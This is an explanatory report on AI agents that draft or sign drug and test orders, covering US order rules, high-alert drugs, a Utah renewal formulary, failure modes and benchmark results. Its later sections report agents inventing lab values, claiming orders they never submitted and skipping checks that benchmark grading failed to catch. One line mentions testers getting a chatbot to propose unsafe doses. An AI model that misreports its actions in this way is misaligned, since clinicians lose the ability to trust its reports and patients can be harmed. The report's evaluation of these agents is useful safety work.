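# AI agents that order high-risk drugs without review: clinical safety, access lockdown and re-certification

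## How a drug or test order is placed, and what an AI agent can do

An order is an instruction in a patient's record to give a drug or carry out a test. A prescription is an order sent to a pharmacy, usually for a drug the patient will take at home. Until recently, only people wrote orders. Hospitals and companies now also use clinical agents, which are AI systems that can read a patient's record and act on it through software tools. Most of these agents prepare orders for a clinician to sign, but in one US state a few are allowed to send prescriptions before any clinician has read them. Such an agent can harm a patient before anyone notices a mistake, so a hospital or regulator needs a way to revoke that permission and some basis for deciding whether to restore it.

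How much harm a wrong order can do depends on who else sees it before it reaches the patient.

### A hospital drug order

A doctor treating a blood clot in a patient's leg might order an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, to be injected twice a day at 1 mg per kilogram of body weight. *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015) divides the path of such an order into five stages: ordering, verifying, dispensing, administering and monitoring. The document is guidance for hospital inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets the conditions hospitals must meet to treat Medicare patients.

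The order begins as a draft, which the doctor can correct or delete before it takes effect. It names the patient, the drug, the dose, the route and how often to give it, and it includes the patient's weight if the dose depends on it. If an 80 kg patient's weight is entered in pounds, as 176, in a field that the software reads as kilograms, the dose more than doubles. CMS tells hospitals to use one uniform approach to recording weight to prevent this kind of error.

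Signing turns the draft into an instruction that other people will carry out. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, to date, time and authenticate every order "promptly". The signature can therefore come after the order is carried out, as when a doctor in the middle of a procedure gives an order aloud and signs it later.

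The order then goes to a pharmacist. CMS expects a pharmacist to review every medication order before the pharmacy releases the first dose, except in an emergency. The pharmacist checks whether the drug suits the patient, whether it duplicates something the patient already takes, whether the dose and route make sense, and whether allergies, interactions or other conditions rule it out. In the example, a dose of 176 mg for a patient of ordinary build should prompt the pharmacist to call the doctor, and the pharmacist can hold the order until the doctor answers. The guidance does not call for another review before later doses, such as the tenth, though the patient's kidneys may be working less well by then.

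Pharmacy staff then prepare and label the drug. CMS suggests extra measures, such as dose limits and double checks, for high-alert drugs, which are especially likely to cause serious harm if used in error.

At the bedside, the nurse confirms the "five rights": right patient, right drug, right dose, right route and right time. The nurse can refuse to give a dose that looks unsafe, and CMS encourages hospitals to welcome such concerns. The patient can also refuse it. But the five rights mostly check whether the dose matches the order. CMS notes that even when a nurse follows all five, a prescribing error can still harm the patient.

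After the injection, staff watch for bleeding and check blood results. They can stop the next dose, but not the one already given. If an order doesn't specify a duration or number of doses, federal rules require it to end automatically after a period that the hospital's medical staff have set in advance.

Any of these people can stop an order, but holding up a correct order for half a day is also a hazard. CMS lists anticoagulants, insulin and antibiotics among the drugs that a hospital may class as time-critical, meaning that a dose given more than thirty minutes early or late might do harm.

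### Prescriptions and tests pass fewer people

Outside the hospital, the chain is shorter. A prescriber signs the prescription and software sends it to a community pharmacy. The pharmacist can question it or decline to fill it, but usually works from the prescription and the pharmacy's own dispensing history, without the full medical record. An insurer may refuse to pay, which stops some prescriptions for reasons that have little to do with safety. The patient then takes the drug at home, where no nurse checks the dose and monitoring depends on the patient noticing a problem or coming back for a blood test. One prescription may also cover several refills, so a mistake can be repeated for months.

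Test orders get even fewer checks than drug orders. Federal rules require both to be dated, timed and signed, but pharmacists review only medication. A laboratory that receives a blood test order checks that the sample is usable and belongs to the right patient. It does not normally check whether the patient needs the test or needs a different one urgently. Imaging departments do screen for some dangers, such as metal implants before a magnetic resonance scan. But for a routine blood test, the person who signs the order is often the only one who considers whether it is the right one. If a clinician fails to order a test the patient needs, nobody later in the process can catch the omission.

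### Who may authorise an order

In the United States, the law usually requires a licensed person to be responsible for each order. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires hospital staff to prepare and give drugs on the orders of the practitioners responsible for the patient's care, and each state decides which professions may prescribe which drugs. In practice, prescribers are doctors and some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that proponents of AI prescribing want these laws, which have underpinned American medicine for over a century, updated to include it. Until then, software can sign orders on its own authority only where a state has waived the rule.

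The rule is looser than it sounds, however, because hospitals already let staff act without a fresh decision by a doctor. They do it through standing orders, a loose term that takes in pre-printed orders, electronic order sets and written protocols. A protocol might tell a nurse to start a certain treatment whenever a patient meets certain criteria. Federal rules attach four conditions:

- The medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders have reviewed and approved the standing order.
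- It is consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines.
- The same groups review it regularly to see whether it is still useful and safe.
- A practitioner responsible for the patient promptly dates, times and authenticates its use in that patient's record.

The signature in the fourth condition can come after the treatment. CMS has explained in a memorandum that the timing of the paperwork should not delay an emergency response, such as that of a rapid response team, which a hospital sends to a patient who is suddenly getting worse. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), staff may give influenza and pneumococcal vaccines without a signed order for the individual patient, if they follow a physician-approved policy and check for contraindications first. Doctors also delegate decisions within a single order. For example, a "pharmacy to dose" order has the pharmacist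 set and adjust the dose of an anticoagulant or antibiotic.

Standing orders are the closest existing precedent for an agent that acts alone, but they fit only partly. A committee can read a protocol in advance and know what it will lead to because the criteria are written down, and the trained staff who apply it can see when a patient is an exception. An agent that only carries out a written protocol comes fairly close to this. If the agent instead reads the notes and picks a drug by its own reasoning, the committee has no text to approve that determines what the agent will do. The federal paragraph on standing orders does not mention software that starts an order by itself.

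### What a clinical agent is

A clinical agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot read or change a patient's record by itself, so developers connect it to software that offers a list of tools, each with a narrow function such as "fetch the latest kidney results" or "create a draft order". The model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs the request against the record system and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers one question. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent if it worked in multiple steps, called on outside tools, kept a memory of the task or coordinated several modules. Systems that only answered a medical question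 from a single prompt did not count.

What the loop can do to a patient also depends on the agent's credential and permissions. A credential is the digital identity that the agent presents to the record system, often a token, which is a string of characters that works like a key card. Permissions are the actions that the record system allows that identity to take. An agent without permission to create orders cannot create one, whatever the model outputs. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a governance guide for academic medical centres, recommends the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task requires. A hospital can apply this principle with SMART on FHIR, a technical standard that can limit an agent to particular kinds of data, for particular patients, during a particular session. The guide also recommends logging every action, including which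 agent acted, on which patient's record, when and with what result. Whoever controls the credential can withdraw it, and an access lockdown depends on this.

Some agents, called computer-use agents, instead work through the ordinary program on screen, clicking and typing as a person would. Landi (2026) reported in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* that several health companies are applying such agents to work that includes referrals and prior authorisations, which are requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. A computer-use agent can do only what the account it uses allows. If a hospital let one work under a doctor's own login, the agent would be able to sign as the doctor, and the log might show only the doctor's name.

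### Four levels of power

"AI prescribing" and "agentic" are both imprecise terms, so it is more useful to ask what the record system will let the agent do. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026) uses "AI prescribing" for everything from a recommendation that a physician reviews to a system that renews prescriptions independently. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers and found no shared definition of "agentic".

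| Level | What the agent does | Permission it needs | Who can still catch its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Finds and summarises parts of the record | Read the record | The clinician, who decides and writes the order |
| Suggesting | Proposes a drug, dose or test | Read the record | The clinician, who must still enter the order |
| Drafting for signature | Fills in the order and leaves it waiting | Create unsigned orders | The clinician who signs; for drugs, also the pharmacist and, in hospital, the nurse |
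| Signing | Makes the order take effect | Release orders | For drugs, the pharmacist and, in hospital, the nurse; for many tests, nobody |

Letting an agent read records carries risks, since a summary that leaves out an allergy can mislead the doctor who relies on it. But the largest step is from drafting orders to signing them. Letting an agent sign removes one of several checks on a hospital drug, and may remove the only check on a routine blood test. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that a human explicitly approve each clinical order an agent places. This recommendation comes from a single guide, which calls it illustrative, and it has no legal force.

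### What products could do by late 2026

AI tools that read patient charts and make suggestions are now common. Epic, the market leader in US record systems, reported that clinicians use its chart-summary feature more than 16 million times a month. Its newer Ergo Visit suggests topics for an appointment and shows how treatments worked for similar patients. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reported that it was live at one health system, Ochsner Health, and with five other physicians. Epic also has a tool for patients, Ask Emmie, which answers health questions using the patient's own chart, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026).

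AI agents that draft orders reached the market during 2026, mostly in software that listens to the visit. In February, Oracle (2026) announced that its agent drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging, and new and refilled prescriptions for physicians to review and approve. Epic released a similar feature the same month. In TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026), a company executive described it as "more of a passive scribe" for now, with plans for a more active assistant. In August, FDB (2026), a supplier of drug data, announced an agent that turns the conversation into a prescription for the clinician to change or approve. The agent will not draft a prescription outside normal prescribing practice unless the clinician overrides it. These are the vendors' own accounts, and none of the three companies reported in its announcement how often clinicians had to correct a draft.

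Signing is much rarer. Interviews that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues finished in December 2025 describe systems that were sold as autonomous but worked under near-total human oversight. The clearest exceptions since then are consumer products in Utah, where the state waived its licensing law for companies such as Nolla Health. Nolla's app chooses an acne treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name, though no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

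Epic's Agent Factory lets hospitals build custom AI agents and run them on their own schedule (TechTarget, *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*). Since October, those agents have also been able to carry out tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Epic is also exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). A hospital that builds its own agent has to decide which permissions to give it, so two hospitals running the same software may have agents with different permissions.

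## Which orders are high-risk

Hospitals and pharmacies keep lists of drugs that need extra care, and anyone deciding which orders an agent may sign would probably start with those lists. The best-known American ones come from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit that collects reports of medication errors. *High-Alert Medications in Community/Ambulatory Care Settings* (2021) defines high-alert drugs by how much harm an error can do, so errors with these drugs may be no more common than errors with others.

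### What is on the lists

ISMP publishes separate lists of high-alert drugs for hospitals, for community and outpatient care, and for long-term care. The hospital list began with six drugs in 1989, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP expands high-alert drugs list*, and the current edition dates from 2024. ISMP revises its lists by surveying practitioners, reading error reports and consulting experts, so the lists reflect informed opinion and don't measure risk.

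The 2024 edition added tranexamic acid injection, which controls bleeding. According to ISMP, staff sometimes mistake the vial for an anaesthetic, and about half of patients die if the drug is injected into the space around the spinal cord. A correct order would not prevent that mistake. The lists cover every step from prescribing to the bedside, so ordering is not always the dangerous step for a listed drug. But for the following drugs, a wrong order alone can do serious harm.

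Insulin lowers blood sugar. The right dose varies so much between patients that an ordinary dose for one is an overdose for another, so no one can tell from the number alone whether a dose is safe. An overdose can cause seizures, brain damage or death within hours, and a person with type 1 diabetes who gets too little insulin can become critically ill within a day or two.

An anticoagulant dose can also be dangerous if it is too high, which causes bleeding, including into the brain, or too low, which allows clots that cause strokes. An agent therefore cannot make these orders safe by choosing the lower dose or refusing to renew the prescription.

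Opioids slow breathing, and other sedatives add to this effect. A dose that a long-term user tolerates can kill someone who has never taken the drug.

Concentrated potassium chloride is a hospital hazard and does not appear on the community list. The heart's rhythm depends on the level of potassium in the blood, and an undiluted dose injected into a vein can stop the heart within minutes. Pharmacy Times' *Stay Aware of Common High-Alert Medications* notes that even a diluted dose can be dangerous if staff don't mix the bag properly. An ISMP newsletter (2024) reported that staff almost infused a bulk package of the concentrate into a patient.

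Chemotherapy kills dividing cells, including those in the bone marrow that make blood. Doctors usually calculate the dose from body size and give the drugs in cycles. After an overdose, the patient may feel fairly well for days before blood counts fall sharply, and many of these drugs have no antidote.

Methotrexate is a chemotherapy drug that people with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take in low doses once a week. Because most tablets are taken daily, a weekly dose can easily be prescribed, dispensed or taken daily by mistake, and a patient who takes it every day can die of bone marrow failure. ISMP's 2025–2026 best practices for community pharmacies cover this error. For hospitals, NursingCenter (2024) summarises ISMP's advice to double-check printed discharge orders and have the patient repeat the instructions back. Software can help with a hard stop, a fixed rule that would block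 any daily methotrexate order unless someone has confirmed a cancer diagnosis.

### High-alert does not mean controlled

A controlled drug is one whose supply the law restricts because people may misuse it or become dependent on it. Opioids are both controlled and high-alert. Insulin, anticoagulants and methotrexate are high-alert but not controlled. Stimulants for attention deficit disorder are controlled but are not on ISMP's community list of high-alert drugs.

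Regulators can confuse controlled drugs with high-risk drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, reports that no AI prescribing pilot in the state may handle controlled drugs, and adds that this limits the pilots to drugs with established safety profiles. That doesn't follow, because excluding controlled drugs reduces the chance that someone tricks an agent into supplying an addictive drug but doesn't reduce the risk of bleeding or low blood sugar from other drugs.

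### The same drug in a different patient

A drug that appears on no list can still be dangerous for a particular patient. ISMP's community list, for example, does not include metformin, lisinopril or spironolactone. Metformin, a common diabetes tablet, leaves the body through the kidneys, so if they fail, it builds up and can contribute to a life-threatening excess of acid in the blood. Lisinopril, a routine blood pressure tablet, can injure or kill a developing fetus. Doctors often combine lisinopril with spironolactone for heart failure, but both drugs raise potassium, so the pair is safe only if someone checks the patient's blood.

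*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026) notes that an order can follow the guidelines and make pharmacological sense but still be unsafe because the patient already takes a similar drug or has poor kidney function. It argues that a system should name any missing information that could change its recommendation. If the last kidney result is two years old, the right response may be to ask for a new one.

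Risk can also change from week to week. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* gives the example of booking a follow-up visit, which is normally low-risk. It becomes riskier if the patient recently had low blood pressure or if a blood test shows worsening kidney function, because a late appointment could then harm the patient.

ISMP's lists also depend on context. The community list includes the class "medications contraindicated during pregnancy", which matters only if the patient is or might become pregnant. The long-term care list from ISMP (2021) includes sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug that the community list omits. If a patient taking it moves into a nursing home, the same tablet is now on the list that applies.

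### Four questions to ask about an order

A high-risk order is one that could cause serious harm to this patient if it is wrong. Four questions help to identify such orders and to decide how to check them:

1. How severe is the harm if the order is wrong?
2. Can anyone undo it?
3. How soon would someone notice?
4. Does the drug need monitoring?

These questions are a proposal, not a rule in force, but they have precedents. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that human review should increase with the severity, irreversibility and monitoring complexity of an action, though they describe their framework as not yet validated. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is similarly less willing to test a use as the possible harm gets worse and harder to undo. The question about noticing matters because an unnoticed error can continue through many doses.

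| Wrong order | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | When would someone notice? | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loratadine, an allergy tablet, renewed after the patient stopped needing it | Minor | Yes, by stopping | Perhaps not for months | None |
| Ten times the right dose of insulin | Brain damage or death | Usually, if the patient gets sugar quickly | Within hours, or too late if the patient is asleep | Blood sugar, often several times a day |
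| Methotrexate daily instead of weekly | Death | Partly; an antidote works best early | After days, when mouth sores or an infection appear | Blood counts, kidneys and liver |
| Lisinopril renewed in early pregnancy | Injury to the fetus | Stopping limits the harm but may not reverse it | Perhaps not for weeks | Kidneys and potassium |

Severity decides whether an order is high-risk, and the other answers help show what kind of check would work. A pharmacist who reviews yesterday's orders each morning would catch the methotrexate error after one or two tablets, probably in time, but would catch the insulin error too late. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly argues that human oversight of agents in general does most good before an irreversible action.

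The best-known published alternative for healthcare agents comes from the survey by Xu and colleagues, who sort uses into four risk tiers:

- R0 covers administrative work, where an error mostly disrupts operations or privacy.
- R1 covers information for patients, where an error may mislead someone about their own care.
- R2 covers support for clinical decisions, where an error may influence diagnosis or treatment even if a clinician signs off.
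- R3 covers direct or time-critical actions, where an error may cause immediate harm.

The survey assigns each use to a tier based on its worst plausible harm and recommends stricter controls for more autonomous agents. An agent that completes tasks without step-by-step approval should have a narrow scope, real-time supervision and a mechanism to stop it immediately. Xu and colleagues describe the tiers as a way to organise oversight, not a regulatory classification.

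The tiers are useful for deciding whether an agent needs clinical oversight, but less useful for distinguishing between orders by risk, because they rank what the agent does in a workflow. An agent that signs prescriptions belongs in R2 or R3 whether it is renewing loratadine or starting chemotherapy. R3's emphasis on immediate harm also fits daily methotrexate badly, since that error kills slowly. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* has a similar limitation. It puts autonomous drug dosing in its highest tier, which may be sensible in intensive care but would not help an outpatient clinic decide which of two tablets is riskier to order.

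*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper about general-purpose software agents, uses the same labels for a different scale. Its R0 is reading without changing anything, and its R3 is an action that is destructive or hard to reverse. It rates each request separately, so one tool can fall into different tiers depending on what the agent asks it to do. This approach suits prescribing better, because the same tool creates orders for every drug.

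### Tests can do harm too

Some tests, like some drugs, can harm patients directly. Taking a blood sample is usually harmless, but many scans use contrast, a dye-like substance that makes blood vessels or organs easier to see. Contrast can cause a severe allergic reaction, and some types can harm patients whose kidneys already work poorly. A computed tomography (CT) scan of the abdomen delivers roughly as much radiation as two or three years of natural background exposure. The added cancer risk from one scan is small, but the exposure is irreversible, and an agent that orders scans too readily would expose many patients to that risk. Invasive tests, such as biopsies, can cause bleeding, infection or a punctured organ.

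Tests also do harm through their results. Suppose an agent orders a test for a disease that 1% of patients have. The test has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 95% of people with the disease, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 95% of people without it. Among 10,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 95 | 495 | 590 |
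| Negative result | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 positive results are correct, or about 16%. The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, is:

probability of disease after a positive result = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Here that gives 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16. If doctors followed every positive result with a biopsy, and one biopsy in a hundred caused a serious complication, about six people would have one, including five who never had the disease.

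A positive result is much more likely to be correct in patients who have a reason to take the test. If 20% of them have the disease, about 83% of positive results are correct. The safety of a test order therefore depends largely on which patient it is for. Ordering many tests at once also makes a false alarm more likely. If a healthy person takes twenty independent tests, each with 95% specificity, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

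The four questions work for tests if the one about monitoring instead asks who will read the result and act on it. An agent that orders a scan has not helped the patient if the report of a tumour goes to an inbox that nobody checks.

Failing to order a test can be worse than ordering an unnecessary one. A patient with chest pain who doesn't get a blood test for heart damage may be sent home while having a heart attack. A patient on lisinopril and spironolactone who goes a year without a potassium test may have no symptoms until they develop a dangerous heart rhythm. A later review will miss such omissions if the reviewer reads only the orders the agent placed.

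Renewing prescriptions automatically could make such omissions more common. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use a prescription's expiry to bring patients in and check on other health problems. If software renews the drug, the patient loses a reason to come in.

Agents could also reduce the problem, since software is good at the tedious work of searching records for overdue tests. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* lists finding missing tests as a low-risk task that an agent may do automatically. The heart failure framework is more cautious and calls for a clinician to confirm any suggestion that kidney monitoring is overdue. The case for letting an agent order a simple blood test that a patient's drug requires seems fairly strong, because missing the test can cause severe harm while an extra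 sample does little. The case is much weaker for a contrast scan.

### A published drug list

These considerations apply to a real formulary, the list of drugs that an AI system from the company Doctronic may renew in Utah. The list is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. It originally had 192 entries. In its proposal, Doctronic excludes controlled substances and says it focuses on drugs with "low abuse potential and established safety profiles". The list contains no insulin, warfarin, methotrexate or opioids, but it includes other drugs that can cause serious harm.

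The table compares six entries with the community list from ISMP (2021). The Utah office has since removed flecainide and butalbital.

| Drug | On ISMP's community list? | How renewing the same dose could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, an anticoagulant | Yes, by name | The patient has aged, lost weight or lost kidney function and now needs less |
| Rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant | Yes, by name | Kidney function has fallen and the drug builds up |
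| Ticagrelor, which stops blood platelets from clumping | Not by name | The planned course after a heart attack has ended, but the bleeding risk continues |
| Glimepiride, a diabetes tablet | Yes, by name | The patient eats less or has weaker kidneys, and blood sugar falls too low |
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms (removed) | No | The patient has developed heart disease, and the drug may now trigger a fatal rhythm |
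| Butalbital with acetaminophen and caffeine, for headaches (removed) | No | Frequent use has led to dependence or to more headaches |

Glipizide, a close relative of glimepiride, is also on both lists. Ticagrelor is harder to classify because ISMP's heading, "antithrombotic agents", includes it in the broad sense of the term, but every example under the heading is an anticoagulant. If the heading does cover ticagrelor, it presumably also covers clopidogrel and low-dose aspirin, which Doctronic may also renew.

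Neither of the drugs that Utah removed is on the community list. Apixaban, rivaroxaban and glimepiride are on it, but the office has announced no change to them. The office gives no reason for the removals in its public explanation. Flecainide rates as high-risk on the four questions because its harm can be fatal and may come without warning. Legal status can be a misleading guide to risk. Butalbital is a controlled barbiturate, but federal rules have long exempted many of its combinations with acetaminophen, so a formulary that excluded only controlled products could allow those combinations.

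The entry for ketorolac, a strong painkiller, also looks odd. Its US label limits treatment with the tablets to five days in total because of the risk of bleeding and kidney damage, but Doctronic's system renews drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the entry refers to the tablets, any of these renewals would exceed that limit. Ketorolac is not on ISMP's community list.

It may still be reasonable to let an agent renew apixaban. The system is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose, and a patient who runs out of apixaban could have a stroke. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues would forbid an AI system to start, stop or substantially modify an anticoagulant on its own, but that does not strictly cover renewing the same dose. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, so the fair comparison may be with a hurried doctor.

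A renewal repeats the old dose, which may no longer be right. For patients with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, the US label for apixaban halves the usual dose if at least two of three things are true: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg per decilitre. Creatinine is a waste product that rises as the kidneys weaken. A patient with a level of 1.6 who correctly takes the full dose at 79 should switch to half of it at 80.

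An agent can read a patient's age from the record, but it needs a blood test for the creatinine. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, the system takes a medical history that covers whether the patient has completed the appropriate monitoring tests. A patient may remember having a blood test without knowing the result. A safer formulary entry would allow apixaban only when the agent has a recent kidney test result and a current weight, and would send all other patients to a clinician.

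## How an AI agent's order goes wrong, and how often

A patient's record may hold dozens of kidney results, and an agent that reads the wrong one can double the dose of an anticoagulant.

### An old kidney result

Suppose a woman of 82 has a blood clot in her lung. She weighs 55 kg and needs treatment-dose enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. The US label gives 1 mg per kilogram of body weight twice a day as a standard treatment dose. If the patient's creatinine clearance is below 30 mL per minute, the label gives the same amount only once a day. Creatinine clearance estimates how much blood the kidneys clean each minute. The usual formula for a woman, known as Cockcroft–Gault, is:

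clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

| | Current result | Old result |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.6 mg/dL | 0.8 mg/dL |
| Calculation | 58 × 55 × 0.85 ÷ 115.2 | 58 × 55 × 0.85 ÷ 57.6 |
| Estimated clearance | About 24 mL/min | About 47 mL/min |
| Dose on the label | 55 mg once a day | 55 mg twice a day |
| Total per day | 55 mg | 110 mg |

An agent that reads the old value does the arithmetic correctly and follows the label, but the woman gets twice the daily dose she should. The drug builds up over the next few days and raises her risk of bleeding in her gut or brain.

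55 mg twice a day is an ordinary dose for someone who weighs 55 kg, so a dose limit in the pharmacy software would let the order through. A hospital pharmacist who opened that day's blood results would catch the error. If the woman were injecting at home, the community pharmacist would probably not see her kidney results.

An agent can get the old value for ordinary reasons. The laboratory tool may list the oldest results first, the agent may rely on a summary from last month, or the new result may be in another hospital's system.

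The rise in creatinine from 0.8 to 1.6 is also a warning. The formula assumes that creatinine is stable, but creatinine lags behind when the kidneys fail quickly, so her true clearance may be lower than 24. An agent that fetches only the latest value would get the label dose right but miss that her kidney function has changed. *ClinicalMC* (2026), a test of language models on cases that develop over time, included a manual review of 200 errors. Some models had overlooked small but important changes in laboratory results, and others had ordered far more tests than the patient needed.

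As with apixaban, a hard stop could require a recent creatinine result, here from the last day or two. The date would have to come from the record rather than the agent, because an agent that picks the wrong result may also give the wrong date for it.

### Other routes to a harmful order

Information can be missing as well as old. If a penicillin allergy appears only in a scanned letter, an agent that searches the allergy list gets an empty result. It would get the same result if the patient had no allergies or if nobody had asked about them.

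An agent can send an order to the wrong patient. It usually identifies the patient by a record number in each request to a tool, and if it reuses the number from its previous task, an otherwise valid order goes to someone else's chart. That person then gets a drug they don't need, and the intended patient goes without.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted this fault and seven others in correct recordings of agents at work to see whether automated checkers would notice. Several of the faults change the dose or the drug. One multiplies or divides a potassium or magnesium dose by ten. Another keeps the number but changes the unit, for example from milliequivalents to milligrams, which makes it a very different amount of potassium. A third replaces the code for the drug or test with a valid code for something else.

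A missed drug interaction usually involves two orders that are each reasonable alone. For example, a patient taking warfarin, an anticoagulant, may get a urinary infection, which is commonly treated with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. This antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, so taking both can cause serious bleeding unless someone adjusts the warfarin dose and monitors the patient's blood. An agent that doesn't retrieve the patient's full drug list can't detect the interaction.

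An incomplete drug list can also lead to duplicate orders. In *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), one model described a patient as not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed pantoprazole, which is one. An agent working from that description might order a second. An agent may also send an order again if the record system is slow to confirm it, and both copies may go through.

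Leaving out a drug can be as dangerous as ordering the wrong one. On Ghafouri's severity scale, failing to replace magnesium in a patient with a very low level is in the same top category as a tenfold overdose, though no clinician reviewed the scale. Liu and colleagues found omissions in which the agent writes the correct drug or test in its note but never creates the order. The next doctor who reads the note may assume that the patient is already on treatment.

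Agents also invent facts, such as a potassium level that differs from the one in the record, and report actions they never took. Sometimes the surrounding software is part of the cause. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) saw agents send orders to an address that the record server would have rejected, but the test software confirmed the orders as successful. If a hospital's software had the same flaw, its agents would report treatment that never happened.

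Finally, the patient may give false information. People forget to mention drugs they take, understate how much they drink, or lie to get a prescription. A doctor in a clinic can see that a patient is drowsy or short of breath, but a text-chat agent has only the patient's answers and any records it can reach. Outside testers have also gotten a prescribing chatbot to propose unsafe doses.

### Tests in simulated records

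Most measurements of these failures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The best-known benchmark for agents that place orders is MedAgentBench, released in 2025. It has 300 tasks written by physicians and a simulated record system containing de-identified data from about 100 real patients. Many of the tasks are small, such as checking a patient's magnesium and ordering a replacement dose if the level is low. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 91% with a second version, which gave the agent better instructions, examples, memory and tools.

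The scoring behind that figure can miss a skipped safety check. Ghafouri took 38 correct runs in which an agent had checked a blood result before ordering a drug, then deleted the check and kept the order. The benchmark's own grading software still passed all 38. An agent could therefore score well on such tasks without looking at the blood result, and its orders would be right only when patients happened to need the drug.

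In the same study, from November 2026, Ghafouri ran two open-weight models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, on the 300 tasks and 15 extra ones about magnesium and potassium. Each model did every task twice, for 1,260 runs. The grading software passed 48% of gpt-oss's runs and 45% of Qwen3's. A stricter set of rules also covered patient identity, dosing and whether the agent had looked at the necessary results, and 25% of all runs broke at least one of these rules. The usual problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions that the agent reported but never submitted.

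However, the stricter rules flagged only nine of the 587 runs that passed the original grading. In all nine, the agent was right not to order anything but had not fetched the result that would justify the decision. The original grading does have this gap, but these two models rarely benefited from it.

Passing a test once also doesn't show that an agent will do the same thing the next time. In September 2026 Bellibatlu and colleagues gave agents 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each, with nothing changed between runs. They used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At the higher setting, Llama placed an order at least once in 43 tasks. Of those 43 tasks, 26 had orders in some runs but not others, and 28 had orders whose content changed, for example the dose or the test. At the lower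 setting, which almost removes chance, the content stayed the same in every task where Llama ordered, though some orders still went to different places in the record system.

These are compressed models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and their rates are weak evidence about larger models. The variation still matters because the benchmark's pass-or-fail results often hid it. In 22 of the 43 tasks, Llama failed all five runs even though its orders differed. A hospital that tracked only the pass rate would not know whether the model was repeating one mistake or making five different ones.

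*PhysicianBench*, from May 2026, sets longer tasks and checks that each order appears in the record afterwards. Liu and colleagues built 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The tasks cover 21 specialties and take 27 tool calls on average. An agent might have to find a patient's old results, work out a stroke risk score, prescribe a drug, order a scan and write a plan. The tasks are split into 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent completes a task only if it satisfies all its checkpoints.

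OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models, completing 46% of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 19%. These figures are from spring 2026 and probably understate what the best agents can do now, because developers have since released stronger models.

The ways the models failed may stay relevant longer than their scores. For GPT-5.5, about 43% of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, 28% documentation, 19% carrying out an action and 10% finding data. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, they had the right general idea but left out a detail, such as the dose, the monitoring plan or a safety warning. Failures to carry out an action made up a similar share of failures for weak and strong models, and mostly occurred because the agent described an order without creating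 it. That problem at least has a simple technical remedy, since software can compare the note with the orders in the record.

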